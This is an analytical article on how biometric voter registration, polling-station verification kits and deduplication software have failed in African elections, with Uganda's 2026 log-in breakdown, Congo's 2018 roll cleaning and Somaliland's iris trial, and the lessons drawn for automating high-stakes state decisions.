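# What failures of election technology in Africa teach about automating high-stakes administration

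## What did African election commissions automate, and why?

Most African states now run parts of their elections with digital equipment. Officials use it mainly to register voters, check their identity on polling day and send results to a national centre. Voters usually still mark a paper ballot. The buyers are election commissions, the public bodies that run elections, such as the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) in Kenya, the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) in Nigeria and the Electoral Commission in Uganda. The Atlantic Council's *Biometrics and digital identity in Africa* (2025) reports that 35 of the continent's 54 countries use biometrics (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints or faces) in their elections.

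Many of these systems have broken down publicly, as Uganda's did in January 2026. Observers, parliaments and supreme courts have examined the breakdowns in public, leaving an unusually full record of how automated state functions fail. That record is useful to any government that wants an AI system to make decisions about large numbers of people.

### From registration to declaration

An election begins months before polling day, with voter registration. An official types in each person's details, takes a photograph and scans their fingers using a biometric kit, a portable device that registers or recognises voters by fingerprint, face or iris. The *ICTs in Elections Database*, kept by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, lists 26 of 51 African countries as capturing both fingerprints and photographs. It lists none of 44 in Europe, mostly because the question does not apply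 there. The country entries date from different years between 2014 and 2025, so the counts are approximate. Officials still print a copy of the register on paper, along with voter's cards in countries that issue them.

The commission then pools the records and looks for people who have registered twice. This step, called deduplication or one-to-many matching, compares every record with every other. Ten million voters make about 50 trillion pairs, so commissions use software. The software can only flag suspicious pairs, and somebody still has to act on them. *Digital dilemmas* (Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis, 2018) reports that in the Democratic Republic of Congo, an audit before the 2011 elections found 700,000 multiple registrations, but officials ruled that it was too late to clean the roll.

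On polling day the kit has the smaller job of verification, or one-to-one matching, which checks a person's claimed identity against one stored record. The voter gives a name or shows a card, the official calls up the record, and the kit compares the voter's fingerprint with the one on file. International IDEA counts 19 African countries, out of 50, that use biometric data to identify voters at the polling station. If the kit fails, officials need a fallback (a procedure that replaces a failed automated step), which is usually to check the printed register. Whether or not the kit works, the voter receives a paper ballot.

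Officials count the ballots by hand at the polling station while party agents watch. Congo and Namibia, which have used electronic voting machines, are exceptions. The officials write the station's totals on a paper result form, which they and the party agents sign. Kenya calls it Form 34A, Nigeria calls it Form EC8A, and Ghanaians call it the pink sheet. Much of the later argument about who won is about this form, because it is the last record people make with the ballots still in view.

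A results transmission system, made up of devices, a network and servers, then carries the polling station's totals or an image of its results form to a central or public site. Kenya's 2017 kits sent both. An official typed in the totals and photographed the signed form, so that the typed totals, the image and the paper original could be checked against one another.

Collation is the official adding-up of polling-station results into constituency and national totals. Software can do the sums, but officials are still supposed to carry paper forms to the collation centre and check the entries against them. In the last step, declaration, an official personally announces the winner and signs for the result.

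### Why commissions bought the machines

The vast majority of countries that adopted biometric registration did so to remove duplicate names from the register, according to the trade-press article *Biometric voter enrollment engenders rewards and risks*. Kenya had a more urgent reason.

About ten million Kenyans voted on 27 December 2007. Three days later the electoral commission of the time announced that President Mwai Kibaki had beaten Raila Odinga. Odinga's side alleged rigging, and the violence that followed killed more than 1,000 people and displaced some 600,000. The political settlement set up the Independent Review Commission under the South African judge Johann Kriegler. Kriegler's commission found that the register included about 1.2 million dead people and left out nearly a third of eligible voters.

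The tallying was no better. Returning officers, who run the election in each constituency, phoned their results to Nairobi ahead of the paper forms. *Kriegler and Waki Reports* (2009), a summary of the two commissions' findings, says the election chairman admitted that the presidential figures in the electoral commission's computer differed from the forms in 32 of 210 constituencies. The Kriegler commission thought it irrelevant whether anyone had rigged the national tally, because the results were already "irretrievably polluted".

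Kriegler's team wanted computerised data entry in the constituencies, secure transmission of each polling station's figures to the national centre, and every polling-station result published on the commission's website. IFES, a foreign organisation that advises election commissions, also urged more technology and told Kenya to consider electronic registration. For the register, however, Kriegler's team wanted the state to enroll people automatically when it issued their national identity cards, rather than buy many new registration kits. The team also blamed much of the disorder in the tallying on returning officers hired without any check that they could do simple arithmetic, and on untrained temporary staff.

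Kenya replaced its old election commission with the IEBC, which bought biometric kits to register voters and separate devices to identify them, and used both for the 2013 election. The IEBC's *Post-Election Evaluation Report* called the registration a "resounding success" but acknowledged "hitches" in the identification devices and in transmitting results.

Opposition parties were often the most eager for election technology. They and civil society groups pressed Ghana's commission into adopting biometric verification in 2012. Kenya's opposition went further and demanded that the 2017 election have no manual fallback. Parliament agreed in 2016, then restored the fallback at the ruling party's insistence. But Congolese opposition parties rejected the 2018 touchscreen voting machines, saying they would aid fraud.

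Donors had their own reasons to pay for equipment. Cheeseman and colleagues point out that it let them support an election without seeming to take sides. When Somaliland acquired a new voter registration system in 2016, donors covered the full cost of EUR 13.5 million, more than EUR 10 per voter.

Martin Acheampong's *Smart Tech, Old Tricks* (2025), written for the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, adds two less flattering motives: politicians can steer big contracts to their allies, and new machines make a government look modern. The evidence for the first is largely press coverage of procurement scandals, several of which never got beyond allegation. The motive is plausible, but this evidence can't show how often it was decisive.

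### More machines, less trust

Acheampong also assembled the broadest dataset on adoption, covering 120 presidential elections in 35 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 2006 and 2025. Central voter databases are the most common tool before polling day, with biometric registration close behind. Commissions commonly use biometric verification on polling day, and electronic transmission, collation software and online results pages afterwards. Countries tend to add tools one election at a time, and only a few elections in the dataset used none.

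Acheampong compares this with surveys by Afrobarometer, a research network that has polled Africans face to face since 1999. Over two decades, the share of people who trust their election commission "not at all" has more than doubled. He concludes that technology is adding to the doubts it is meant to remove. Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland (2026) report the latest figures in *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies*. Across 37 countries, 38% of people trust their commission somewhat or a lot, and 57% trust it just a little or not at all.

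In particular elections he may well be right. When Zimbabwe's opposition found duplicate and ghost entries in the new biometric roll of 2018, the roll became one more thing to distrust. The two trends are much weaker evidence than the cases, and the best reason to doubt them comes from Afrobarometer itself. Adaba and Boio (2024), in *A travers l'Afrique, la confiance populaire envers les principaux dirigeants et institutions*, followed trust in 11 kinds of institution and leader in 30 countries. Six of them are enough to see the problem:

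| Share who trust it somewhat or a lot | 2011/13 | 2021/23 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 52% | 33% | −19 |
| President | 60% | 48% | −12 |
| Courts | 59% | 49% | −10 |
| Election commission | 48% | 40% | −8 |
| Police | 52% | 47% | −5 |
| Army | 66% | 64% | −2 |

Parliaments and courts lost more trust than the election commissions did, though only the commissions bought fingerprint kits for polling stations. The decline therefore had a broader cause than election technology. The technology may still have contributed, because a botched election could easily lower people's opinion of the president and parliament it produced.

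Causation may also run the other way, since commissions bought the machines because people already distrusted the commissions. Nor does distrust consistently accompany fingerprinting across countries. Nigeria takes voters' fingerprints and Congo-Brazzaville, according to International IDEA's 2021 entry, does not, yet 83% of people in Nigeria and 77% in Congo-Brazzaville distrust their commissions. Tanzania and Senegal take fingerprints too, but 79% of Tanzanians and 69% of Senegalese trust their commissions. The Tanzanian interviews predate the disputed election of October 2025.

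The evidence from Ghana looks less favorable to the technology. The news site MyJoyOnline, citing Afrobarometer data, reports that trust in the election commission fell from 75% in 2005 to 33% in 2022, while trust in the courts fell from 62% to 36%. In the middle of that period Ghana adopted biometric voting, but the commission also went from a widely respected chair to one whom fewer people trusted. A proper test, which Acheampong's analysis does not include, would compare trust before and after adoption in countries that adopted at different times.

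### The case for the machines, and their hidden costs

Advocates argue that each technology prevents a known kind of fraud or error. Deduplication removes duplicate registrations, verification stops one person voting in another's name, and fast transmission leaves less time to alter results between the polling station and the capital. Some evidence supports them. Commonwealth observers credited biometric voter cards with much of the improvement in Nigeria's 2015 election, and Kenya's 2013 register seems to have been more transparent than any before it. The alternative was also a badly run paper system, like the one Kenya used in 2007.

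Cheeseman and colleagues accept most of this, but they are puzzled that adoption sped up just as evidence of the technology's limits was growing. They attribute this partly to money and partly to what they call fetishisation, the habit of crediting a device with powers it does not have. In October 2017, weeks after Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election that made heavy use of digital equipment, 58% of Kenyans polled by Ipsos agreed that elections with digital technology are *always* more free and fair.

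Their main argument is that election technology draws money and attention away from other safeguards, so an election can be less well guarded when the technology fails than if nobody had bought it. The equipment for Kenya's 2013 election cost an estimated US$120 million, about US$10 a voter. According to European Union figures, the main domestic observer group had 17,000 people in 2007, while its successor had just over 7,000 in 2013. The opposition, counting on the technology, had no agent in more than a tenth of polling stations. Then the transmission system collapsed and the commission fell back on paper. Odinga's side alleged that the failure was deliberate cover for rigging, but struggled to produce evidence, partly because so few of its own people had been present.

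A second drawback is that fewer people can follow what is going on. During the 2017 dispute, Kenya's opposition held a press conference and handed out what it said was a log from the commission's servers, but nobody there had the skills to tell whether it was genuine.

Cheeseman and colleagues contrast Kenya with Ghana's 2016 election. Ghana's main opposition party did not trust the commission, so it recruited and trained its own agents, photographed the pink sheets and ran its own tally. It won the election and never needed the evidence. Since 2012, the commission had also retrained staff and arranged other ways for people to vote if the kits did not recognise them. Cheeseman and colleagues conclude from the contrast that election technology helps most where the commission is already independent, and so is likely to help least in the countries that most need it.

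Kenya's 2013 election is well documented, but the evidence for the wider claim that equipment displaced observers is weaker. Observer numbers fell as equipment budgets rose, but the paper acknowledges that this correlation does not prove causation, and the official reason for the smaller observer team in Kenya was that the 2007 effort had been chaotic. Ghana and Kenya also differ in many ways besides the independence of their commissions. The paper calls on commissions and donors to ask, country by country, whether anyone can run and check the machines, rather than to abandon them.

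### Elections as high-stakes administration

That question applies well beyond elections. High-stakes administration means making large numbers of state decisions in which errors deprive people of rights, income, identity or office. Examples include deciding who may vote and who gets a pension.

Elections, like other high-stakes administration, involve large numbers of people and fixed deadlines. If voter verification kits wrongly reject 1% of ten million voters, they turn away 100,000 people, more than any help desk can deal with by the evening. Cheeseman and colleagues observe that biometric registration, which is spread over weeks, tends to go better than biometric verification, which has to get through millions of people in a day. Benefit payments and school places also have deadlines, though less strict ones.

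Losing candidates have reason to call a technical fault fraud, and an incumbent may have reason to cause one. Of the 120 elections in Acheampong's dataset, 82 led to court cases. A welfare ministry with a savings target also has a stake in its own errors.

Finally, the decisions are hard to undo. Under Kenyan law in 2007, a candidate could challenge a result only after it was announced, and a petition could take months or years while the declared winner governed. Similarly, someone wrongly removed from a benefits list by a computer may eventually get the arrears, but goes without the money until then.

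In much of Africa, elections and other government administration already share equipment. The Atlantic Council finds that 49 countries use some kind of biometric system, for national identity and immigration as well as voting. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reports that governments now use biometric IDs to grant access to services from medical treatment to voter registration, and that people the state has not registered are increasingly shut out.

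## Why do biometric kits fail at the polling station?

Uganda's Electoral Commission bought 109,142 biometric kits for the general election of 15 January 2026, enough for each of the country's 50,739 polling stations to have one and a spare. They cost 268.38 billion shillings, about US$80 million. By 9:30 on election morning, the commission was telling officials to check voters against the printed register instead.

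The kits were meant to verify voters. Three weeks before the vote, the Government of Uganda's *Electoral Commission (Adoption and Manner of Use of Biometric Voter Verification System)* (2025) regulations made biometric verification compulsory at every polling station. Under these regulations, if a voter's fingerprint doesn't match, the official tries the kit's camera.

The operator and the presiding officer, who runs the polling station, must both log in to a kit before it can be used. Each kit opens only for the officials assigned to it. An election officer quoted in *Museveni blames EC over voter verification kit failure, orders probe* (Etukuri and Karugaba, 2026) explained that districts send the officials' details and national identity numbers to IT staff at headquarters, who assign each person to a kit. Nationally, the correct details for about 100,000 people had to be in the right kits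 by seven in the morning.

### The morning of 15 January

Queues had formed by 6:30 and polling should have begun at 7:00, but at many stations officials couldn't unlock the biometric kits. The Observer (2026), a Ugandan newspaper, reported that a polling assistant in the Kampala suburb of Makerere-Kikoni told voters that staff were waiting for an activation code from the electoral commission and that nobody could vote without biometric verification. Officials had reason to be strict, because under the new regulations a presiding officer who failed to use the kit risked three months in prison.

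Some stations received no kits. In Ssumbwe Parish, in Wakiso District near Kampala, none of the 34 kits promised to 17 polling stations arrived. Elsewhere, polling assistants didn't turn up, and supervisors offered people in the queue 100,000 shillings to stand in for the day. The stand-ins could hand out ballot papers, but presumably couldn't log in to kits that headquarters had assigned to other people.

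At about 9:00 a commissioner told journalists that the commission had suspended the kits where they had failed. Some candidates disputed whether this was legal. Etukuri and Karugaba (2026) found in *Uganda Election* that by 10:30 the news had not reached several of the polling stations they visited.

The AU–COMESA–IGAD Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026) reports an average delay of three hours. Its observers, from the African Union and two regional blocs, visited 488 polling stations. Late staff and ballot materials caused part of the delay, and two stations in Wakiso opened only at noon and 1 p.m. The commission extended voting by one hour, though some stations closed at the original time. Burundi Times' *EAC observers report smooth voting despite delays in Uganda* (2026) reports that East African Community observers, who covered 184 stations, also found an average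 delay of three hours. KT Press' *Uganda elections EAC observers flag delays and internet shutdown* (2026) adds that some voters left without casting a ballot. One security guard in the queue at Naguru had to be at work by 8:30.

Nobody knows how many people didn't vote because of the delay. Turnout fell from 59.35% in 2021 to 52.5% in 2026. *UHRC audit of 2026 polls reveals logistical gaps, technology failures* (Kabayo, 2026) reports that the Uganda Human Rights Commission found particularly low participation in Kampala and Wakiso, where many stations had opened late. But the authorities had also shut down the public internet two days before the election, and observers heard many reports of arrests and intimidation. The kits may account for some of the fall, but these figures can't show how much.

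President Yoweri Museveni voted at about 11:30 in western Uganda, at a station where the biometric kit had started. The kit rejected his right thumb and then his left before accepting a scan of his face (Mugabi, 2026, *Uganda election*). Museveni blamed the angle at which officials had originally taken his prints. The regulations had provided for this fault, which was different from the one that delayed voting in most of the country.

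### Late codes, bad software or sabotage?

Anonymous sources quoted in allAfrica's *Uganda: EC Says BVVK Machines Worked in 16 Districts* (2026) blamed logistics. They said operators and access codes had arrived late in some areas, but the biometric voter verification kits (BVVKs) had worked wherever officials had what they needed. The 16 districts where the Electoral Commission said the kits worked are a small share of Uganda's 146 districts and cities.

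The minister for information technology, Chris Baryomunsi, blamed software. He told MPs on 29 January that technicians had fixed the fault and that the kits had worked in later local elections (Parliament of Uganda, *Gov't to present statement on failure of voter verification machines*, 2026). Museveni said that nothing was wrong with the machines and that people at the commission had held back the operators' details, in some cases until 9:00 on polling day. He wanted to know whether they had done so deliberately. The commission's chair, Simon Byabakama, dismissed the talk of sabotage.

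These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an operator's details reach headquarters late, the operator can't log in. An administrator would call that a logistical problem, an engineer might blame a badly designed log-in system, and a suspicious president might look for someone to blame. The Eastern Africa Standby Force's *Preliminary Statement* (2026), based on visits to 113 polling stations by observers from a regional peacekeeping body, describes only the symptom, which was that presiding officers couldn't log in because the system could not verify their credentials.

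Ordinary hardware faults are a poor explanation for the failures. If each kit independently had a one-in-twenty chance of being faulty on arrival, both kits would be faulty at one station in 400, or about 127 stations nationwide. The African Union's mission found no working kits at most of the stations it visited, so a shared cause is far more likely. Two days before the vote, Byabakama had said of the paired kits, "We don't expect both of them to fail." That was reasonable for flat batteries and cracked screens, but a spare kit doesn't help when the same missing credential locks both.

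Late data may be the shared cause, but press reports offer two other explanations. The Independent's *What Uganda's BVVK failures reveal about Biometric elections* (2026) cites unnamed sources familiar with the technology, who said nobody had erased the trial log-ins used in training or properly reset the kits. Uganda Mirror's *Shs50bn BVVK Disaster* (2026) reports that on the eve of the election an IT officer told presiding officers to log in with new QR codes instead of identity cards and voter location slips (which show people where to vote), and that only 12 districts managed the change. This would explain why kits worked in some districts and failed in others, but so would late data, since each district sent in its own operators' details. The Uganda Mirror also relies on unnamed sources and puts the cost of the kits at about 50 billion shillings, less than a fifth of the usual figure,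 so its account deserves little weight.

The internet shutdown may have made things worse by stopping last-minute log-in data from arriving. Whether it did depends on what connection the commission was using, which remains unclear. A shutdown shouldn't stop a kit that officials have already set up, because the kits hold voters' data in memory and work offline, as The Observer explained before the election.

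The evidence for sabotage is thin. The head of the science unit in Museveni's office told him by phone that some commission staff had been late with the data, but this does not show that the delay was deliberate. Opposition leaders instead accused the government of holding up voting in their strongholds. Biometric Update relays a report that the failures affected both sides' strongholds, which counts against a plan to target one of them.

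Museveni ordered an inquiry on polling day. The justice minister, Norbert Mao, said within hours that an investigation had begun, according to The Independent's *Uganda: Government to probe faulty voter biometric kits* (2026). The same outlet's *EC keeps voters guessing over Biometric kits ahead of Local Government polls* (2026) reports that he also demanded a forensic audit. On 29 January parliament's deputy speaker directed Mao to present a statement on the failure.

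No findings appear to have become public since. A losing candidate asked the Supreme Court for a forensic audit but withdrew the request before the judges ruled on it, allAfrica reports. In July the commission began its own review of the election. *Uganda: EC Begins 2026 Election Review* (allAfrica, 2026) describes a meeting at which the commission's deputy chair discussed voter education and the declaration of results at tally centres, with no mention of the kits.

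The Auditor General's report for the year to June 2025 found that the commission's IT policy was a draft unchanged since 2013, with no detailed procedures for carrying out tasks, according to a summary in Red Pepper's *EC Gambles on Kamugisha as Dossier Exposes Mismanaged Billions, Weak Policies* (2026). The audit predates the election and can't explain what happened on 15 January, but it makes it more plausible that the commission could lose track of 100,000 log-ins.

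So it is still unclear why the log-ins failed, whether anyone meant them to, and at how many stations the kits worked. A record of when each operator's details reached headquarters and then the kit would probably answer most of these questions.

### When the kit does not start

Most of Uganda's trouble came from kits that officials could not start using. Kits can also start but reject genuine voters, or recognise everyone but too slowly to get through the queue. These failures are worth distinguishing because they have different causes and remedies.

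In Namibia's general election of 27 November 2024, officials checked voters with electronic tablets, some of which overheated or ran out of power. Some people queued for 12 hours, and the president extended voting at certain stations to 29 and 30 November. Ghana had similarly extended voting to a second day in 2012 when its kits broke down. Namibia's polling stations also ran short of ballot papers, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the tablets caused.

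Uganda had prepared for Namibia's problem. The commission's spokesperson said the batteries would last more than twelve hours, and a power bank and the second kit were there as backup. Officials had also shown the kits to MPs and journalists in December, apparently without trouble. But a demonstration with a few kits mainly tests whether they can recognise people. It can't test whether headquarters can match 100,000 officials to their machines, so the African Union's mission and the Uganda Human Rights Commission both called for proper trials before polling day.

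Nigeria held such a trial on 28 November 2026, less than two months before its next presidential election. INEC, the election commission, tested voter verification and results uploading at 17,676 polling units. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria: Pt State of the Race* (2026), the monitoring group Yiaga Africa sent observers to 300 of them and reported malfunctioning devices and late starts, with only 36% of the units having begun by 9:30. The trial went poorly, but INEC has some weeks to act on the findings.

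### When the kit rejects a genuine voter

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the kit calculates how similar the new scan is to the stored one and accepts the voter if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which at a polling station would let one person vote as another, but it increases false non-matches, in which the kit fails to recognise a registered voter.

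Dust, moisture, worn skin and a bad scan at registration all lower a fingerprint's match score. The Independent reports that in some countries officials could not capture fingerprints at all from more than 10% of voters, and that old people and manual labourers are among the worst affected.

Nigeria's card readers are the best-known case. In the presidential election of 28 March 2015, officials had to accredit President Goodluck Jonathan by hand because the readers could not match his fingerprints. In a public trial three weeks earlier, the readers had read voters' chip cards reliably but matched only 59% of fingerprints. The electoral commission, INEC, later said that some officials had not peeled the protective film off the scanner, so a high rejection rate need not be the software's fault.

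Under Nigeria's procedure, if the card reader accepted a voter's card but not their fingerprint, an official could fill in a form and let them vote.

Being rejected by a biometric kit can alarm a voter. According to The Observer, a kit at a polling station in Wakiso failed to recognise a woman's fingerprints in 2021. She wiped her hands on her dress and tried again, and the presiding officer restarted the machine twice. "If it cannot see me, will you remove my vote?" she asked. The officials eventually switched to a manual check.

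Uganda had 21,649,068 registered voters in 2026, or about 427 per polling station. Suppose the kits wrongly rejected 3% of them, a figure chosen purely for illustration and not a measurement of Uganda's kits. If everybody voted:

- 427 × 0.03 ≈ 13 people rejected at each station
- 21.65 million × 0.03 ≈ 650,000 people rejected nationwide

At the actual turnout of 11,366,201, the same rate would mean about seven people failing the check per station and 341,000 nationwide. That is more than the 275,353 invalid ballots, which the Uganda Human Rights Commission already considered too many. Adding face recognition as a second check would help a good deal, but even if it cleared four in every five of these people, about 68,000 would still fail both checks, or one or two per station.

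An official can deal with one or two people by hand, or even 13, if the rules allow another way to identify them. The average also understates the problem in some places. A village of elderly farmers could have far more rejections than an office district with the same kits.

### When the queue moves too slowly

The African Union's observers reported that at the few Ugandan stations where the kits worked, queues moved more slowly than at stations where officials used the printed register. The mission names only three such places and gives no timings, so this is only an impression. It is plausible, though, because a voter whose fingerprint fails has to try again and then face the camera.

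Uganda's electoral commission had planned for the time that checking voters would take. It capped polling stations at 600 voters and said a kit needed 25 to 30 seconds for each. At 30 seconds, 600 voters take five hours, and the polls were due to stay open for nine. But the plan assumed that stations would open at 7:00. If a station opens at 10:00 with 200 people already waiting, the last of them waits another hour and forty minutes.

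Registration can be much slower, because officials have to capture the biometrics as well as check them. During registration in January 2025, an MP said a machine operator had reported handling only 50 people a day, according to Uganda Mirror (2025). Another MP complained that there were 2,703 kits for 10,595 parishes, or about one for every four. The figure of 50 is second-hand and may describe one bad location, but so few kits would produce long queues however well they worked.

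Nigeria has recently tried to shorten its queues by lowering the maximum number of registered voters per device from 1,250 to 850. Its polling day lasts six hours, or 21,600 seconds. If every registered voter turned up, this is how long an official would have for each:

| Voters per device | Opens on time | Opens one hour late | Opens three hours late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 (old limit) | 17 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
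| 850 (new limit) | 25 seconds | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

The new limit raises the time available per voter from 17 seconds to 25, but an hour's delay uses up half of that gain. If Nigeria's devices are about as fast as Uganda claimed its own were, they can just about check a voter in 25 seconds, but not in 17.

Full turnout is unrealistic. Only about 27% of registered Nigerians voted in the 2023 presidential election, and at that turnout a device had about a minute per voter even under the old limit. The lower limit will matter most at busy polling units and where many people arrive at the same hour. At 30 seconds each, a device can handle 720 people in six hours, which is 58% of the old maximum and 85% of the new one.

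### What better matching would change

Better matching would mainly help people like the woman in Wakiso. If Uganda's kits wrongly rejected 1.5% of voters instead of 3%, the number turned away at full turnout would fall from about 13 per station to six. Queues would also move a little faster, since fewer people would need a second attempt. But software can do little with a badly taken print or fingers worn smooth. Voters with these problems need a new scan at registration or another way to prove who they are.

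More accurate biometric matching would not have helped with the missing kits in Ssumbwe Parish or the overheating tablets in Namibia. It might have helped a little with Uganda's log-in failures. Museveni mentioned that the operators' photographs had reached the machines late, so the kits may have used face recognition to identify their operators, and some may have rejected operators whose details they held. But such errors would affect scattered individuals, and would not normally lock out both officials on both kits across most of a district, as missing or wrong log-in data could.

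Shortening queues requires more devices per voter and polling stations that open on time. The electoral commission's technical director told MPs that Uganda's kits were already an upgrade on those used in 2016 and 2021 (allAfrica, *Uganda: EC Trains MPs On Biometric Voting Kits Use*, 2025). For the 2026 election, a full rehearsal of the log-in would probably have helped more than another upgrade.

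## How do voter-roll algorithms make mistakes?

A voter whom a biometric kit rejects on polling day at least knows about it and can argue. Deduplication happens months earlier in a data centre, and people it wrongly removes from the register may not find out until they come to vote. In 2018 the Democratic Republic of Congo's election commission, CENI, struck off 6.8 million of its 46.9 million registrations, according to an audit by the intergovernmental organisation of French-speaking countries, OIF (2018).

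### From fingerprint to deletion

An official captures images of the voter's fingerprints, face or irises. Software reduces each image to a template, a compact numerical description of its distinctive features, such as the points where the ridges of a fingerprint end or fork. It then scores how similar the templates in two records are, as a kit does at the polling station, and lists every pair whose score passes a set threshold as suspected duplicates. Reviewers compare the two records and decide whether they belong to the same person. If they do, the commission should delete one record and keep the other.

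*Trial Somaliland Voting Register De-Duplication Using Iris Recognition* (Bowyer, Ortiz and Sgroi, 2015) reports scores from a trial in Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991. The software rated pairs of iris images from 0, for no match, to 1,557, for two copies of the same image. The right eyes of two different people scored 62. Two images of one person's left eye scored 303, and two of another person's left eye scored 320. A threshold of 100 would have sorted these three pairs correctly. But for both of the people whose left eyes matched, two images of the right eye scored 0. One of these eyes apparently had a cataract and the other a corneal condition, and the software drew the edge of the iris in a different place in each image, so no threshold could have matched them.

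The threshold involves the same trade-off as on polling day, but the opposite error harms genuine voters. A false non-match at the polling station can stop a genuine voter from being recognised. In deduplication it only leaves a duplicate on the register, while a false match can deprive someone of their vote. A commission that mainly wants to protect genuine voters should therefore set a fairly low threshold on its polling-station kits and a high one in its data centre.

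### Two hundred trillion pairs

A register of *n* records contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the register roughly quadruples the number of pairs that software could wrongly match. Twenty million records make about 200 trillion pairs. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a billion, it produces about 200,000 false matches, and at one in a trillion it produces about 200.

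Suppose that this register also contains 500,000 real duplicate pairs. The error rates below are invented for illustration, but they show how the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | False match rate | False pairs | False non-match rate | Real duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in a billion | 200,000 | 1% | 5,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 100 billion | 2,000 | 2% | 10,000 |
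| High | 1 in a trillion | 200 | 4% | 20,000 |

At the low threshold, 29% of the pairs on the list are false. Switching to the high threshold leaves almost no false pairs on the list, but it also leaves 15,000 more duplicates on the roll.

NIST, the US standards institute, tests fingerprint and face matchers on large collections of images. Its results can help a commission choose a product, but they can't show how well the product will work with that commission's own scanners, operators and voters. The commission needs a trial like Somaliland's to find that out.

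Somaliland used faces and fingerprints to clean its voter register for the 2010 election. An official report quoted by Bowyer and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the records were still fraudulent or duplicates afterwards. Registration officers had given in to pressure from local elders, and many of the images were too poor to match.

In June 2014 the election commission collected 1,062 trial records in two cities and planted duplicates among them. It sent the eye images to researchers at the University of Notre Dame in the United States without telling them how many duplicates there were. The researchers counted a pair of records as duplicates if both eyes matched and as different people if neither did. In 40 of the 563,391 pairs, only one eye matched. Two researchers independently examined each of these and agreed that 33 were different people and seven were the same person. The final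 list included all 457 duplicate pairs and no false matches.

Finding no false matches among half a million pairs is an excellent result, but that is too few pairs to show whether the error rate is as low as one in a billion. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as one in 188,000.

The 33 pairs of strangers with one matching eye are more informative. Bowyer and colleagues had assumed an idealised rate of one false match per million comparisons of single eyes. Since both eyes have to match, the rate for a pair of people would be one in a trillion, or about two false duplicates among the two trillion pairs in a full Somaliland register. At the assumed single-eye rate, the trial should have produced about one pair of strangers with a matching eye. It produced 33, or one false match for every 34,000 comparisons of eyes. If false matches in the two eyes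 are independent, both eyes would falsely match in about one pair in 1.2 billion. Somaliland could then expect about 1,700 false duplicates, and a country with 20 million voters about 170,000.

A commission could reduce these numbers by raising the threshold, because the trial counted any score above zero as a match. Somaliland's reviewers could also handle 1,700 pairs. The territory adopted iris recognition, and its supplier said the system had found an estimated 30,000 duplicates, according to Biometric Update's *Somaliland election saw Iris ID technology deployed*.

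### Congo's missing fingerprints

Congo tried to clean a register more than twenty times the size of Somaliland's. Its electoral commission, CENI, searched for duplicates first by name and other text, then by fingerprint and face. *Neurotechnology reveals 5M duplicates in Democratic Republic of Congo's voter database* (The Next Web, 2018) reports that the biometric supplier, Neurotechnology, ran 46.5 million records through 11 servers in under two months and flagged more than 5.3 million duplicates. That many records make about 1.1 quadrillion pairs, so a false match rate of one in a billion would produce more than a million false pairs, and even one in a trillion would produce about 1,100.

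CENI and Neurotechnology said that nearly 300 people had reviewed and confirmed the duplicates, along with more than 900,000 records of people who seemed too young to vote. If 300 reviewers split 6.2 million records over two months without a day off, each would have to review about 345 a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than a minute and a half per record, which is enough time to compare two photographs but not to ask anyone a question.

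Most of the deletions were probably still justified. OIF found that duplicates had made up 43% of voters in Sankuru province and 35% in Tshuapa, and that a high proportion of the duplicates were men. Random software errors would have been spread more evenly across the country, so somebody had probably padded the roll in these provinces. Poor fingerprint capture could also explain the pattern, because OIF found that many of the worst registration centres for missing fingerprints were in the same two provinces.

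The weakest part of the register is the 16.6% of remaining voters, about 6.6 million people, for whom CENI had no fingerprints. It had all ten prints for 77% and between one and nine for another 6%. Worn fingers may account for some of the missing prints, but experts cited by The Sentry (2018), an investigative organisation, considered the share abnormally high. OIF blamed a rule that let the head of a registration centre approve a voter without taking prints, with too little control over when this was allowed. The law still counted these people as voters, rightly, since most had presumably done nothing wrong, but the software could compare them only by face and text.

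The OIF estimated that at most 0.34% of the cleaned roll, about 136,000 entries, might still be duplicates. The true share could be higher, because the estimate came from a text search on eight criteria. That search would miss someone who registered twice under different names and gave no fingerprints, and only the earlier face match could have caught them.

Genuine voters can also lose their place on the roll if their biometric data is captured poorly, even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. The system rejected 26,073 Congolese registrations because it couldn't read the biometric data.

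### What matching cannot repair

Nigeria's INEC removed a larger share of new voters than Congo did. INEC's *Report of the 2023 General Election* (2024) says that 12,298,944 people completed registration between June 2021 and July 2022. INEC searched for duplicates first by photograph and then by fingerprint and face. It compared the flagged pairs and invalidated 2,780,756 records, or 22.6% of the completed registrations.

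An outsider can't tell from these totals how many removals were correct. The new records alone make about 76 trillion pairs, so a false match rate of one in 27 million would wrongly flag about 2.8 million pairs. The second search makes an error on that scale unlikely, and many people had probably registered again when they should have asked for a transfer or a replacement card. INEC says it deleted the new record, which leaves an existing voter with the old one, but its account doesn't include which record it kept when a person had made two new ones.

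In November 2022 INEC displayed the roll to the public and received 53,234 objections, all of which it says led to removals. They show what the software had missed:

| Reason for the objection | Entries | Could better matching have found them? |
|---|---|---|
| Under age | 20,968 | No |
| Registered more than once | 18,673 | Yes, if the biometrics were usable |
| Dead | 12,937 | No |
| Not Nigerian | 656 | No |

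Nearly two-thirds of these entries were errors in the data. Even a perfect matching algorithm would not detect errors in entries that have no duplicate. Examples include the entries of a dead woman who registered once, a 16-year-old who gave a false date of birth, and a citizen whom officials have recorded as a refugee, as has happened in Kenya.

Kenya's register had similar faults before the 2022 election. According to The Carter Center's *Carter Center Election Expert Mission to Kenya 2022* (2023), the auditing firm KPMG identified 481,711 duplicate records, 246,465 dead voters and 226,143 people registered with identity or passport numbers that weren't theirs. The IEBC removed these entries "to a significant extent". Dead voters can be found only if their deaths were recorded, so those whose families never reported the death stay on the roll. KPMG found more dead voters than the 233,211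 votes by which William Ruto won the presidency, but an entry adds a vote only if somebody gets past the identity check and uses it.

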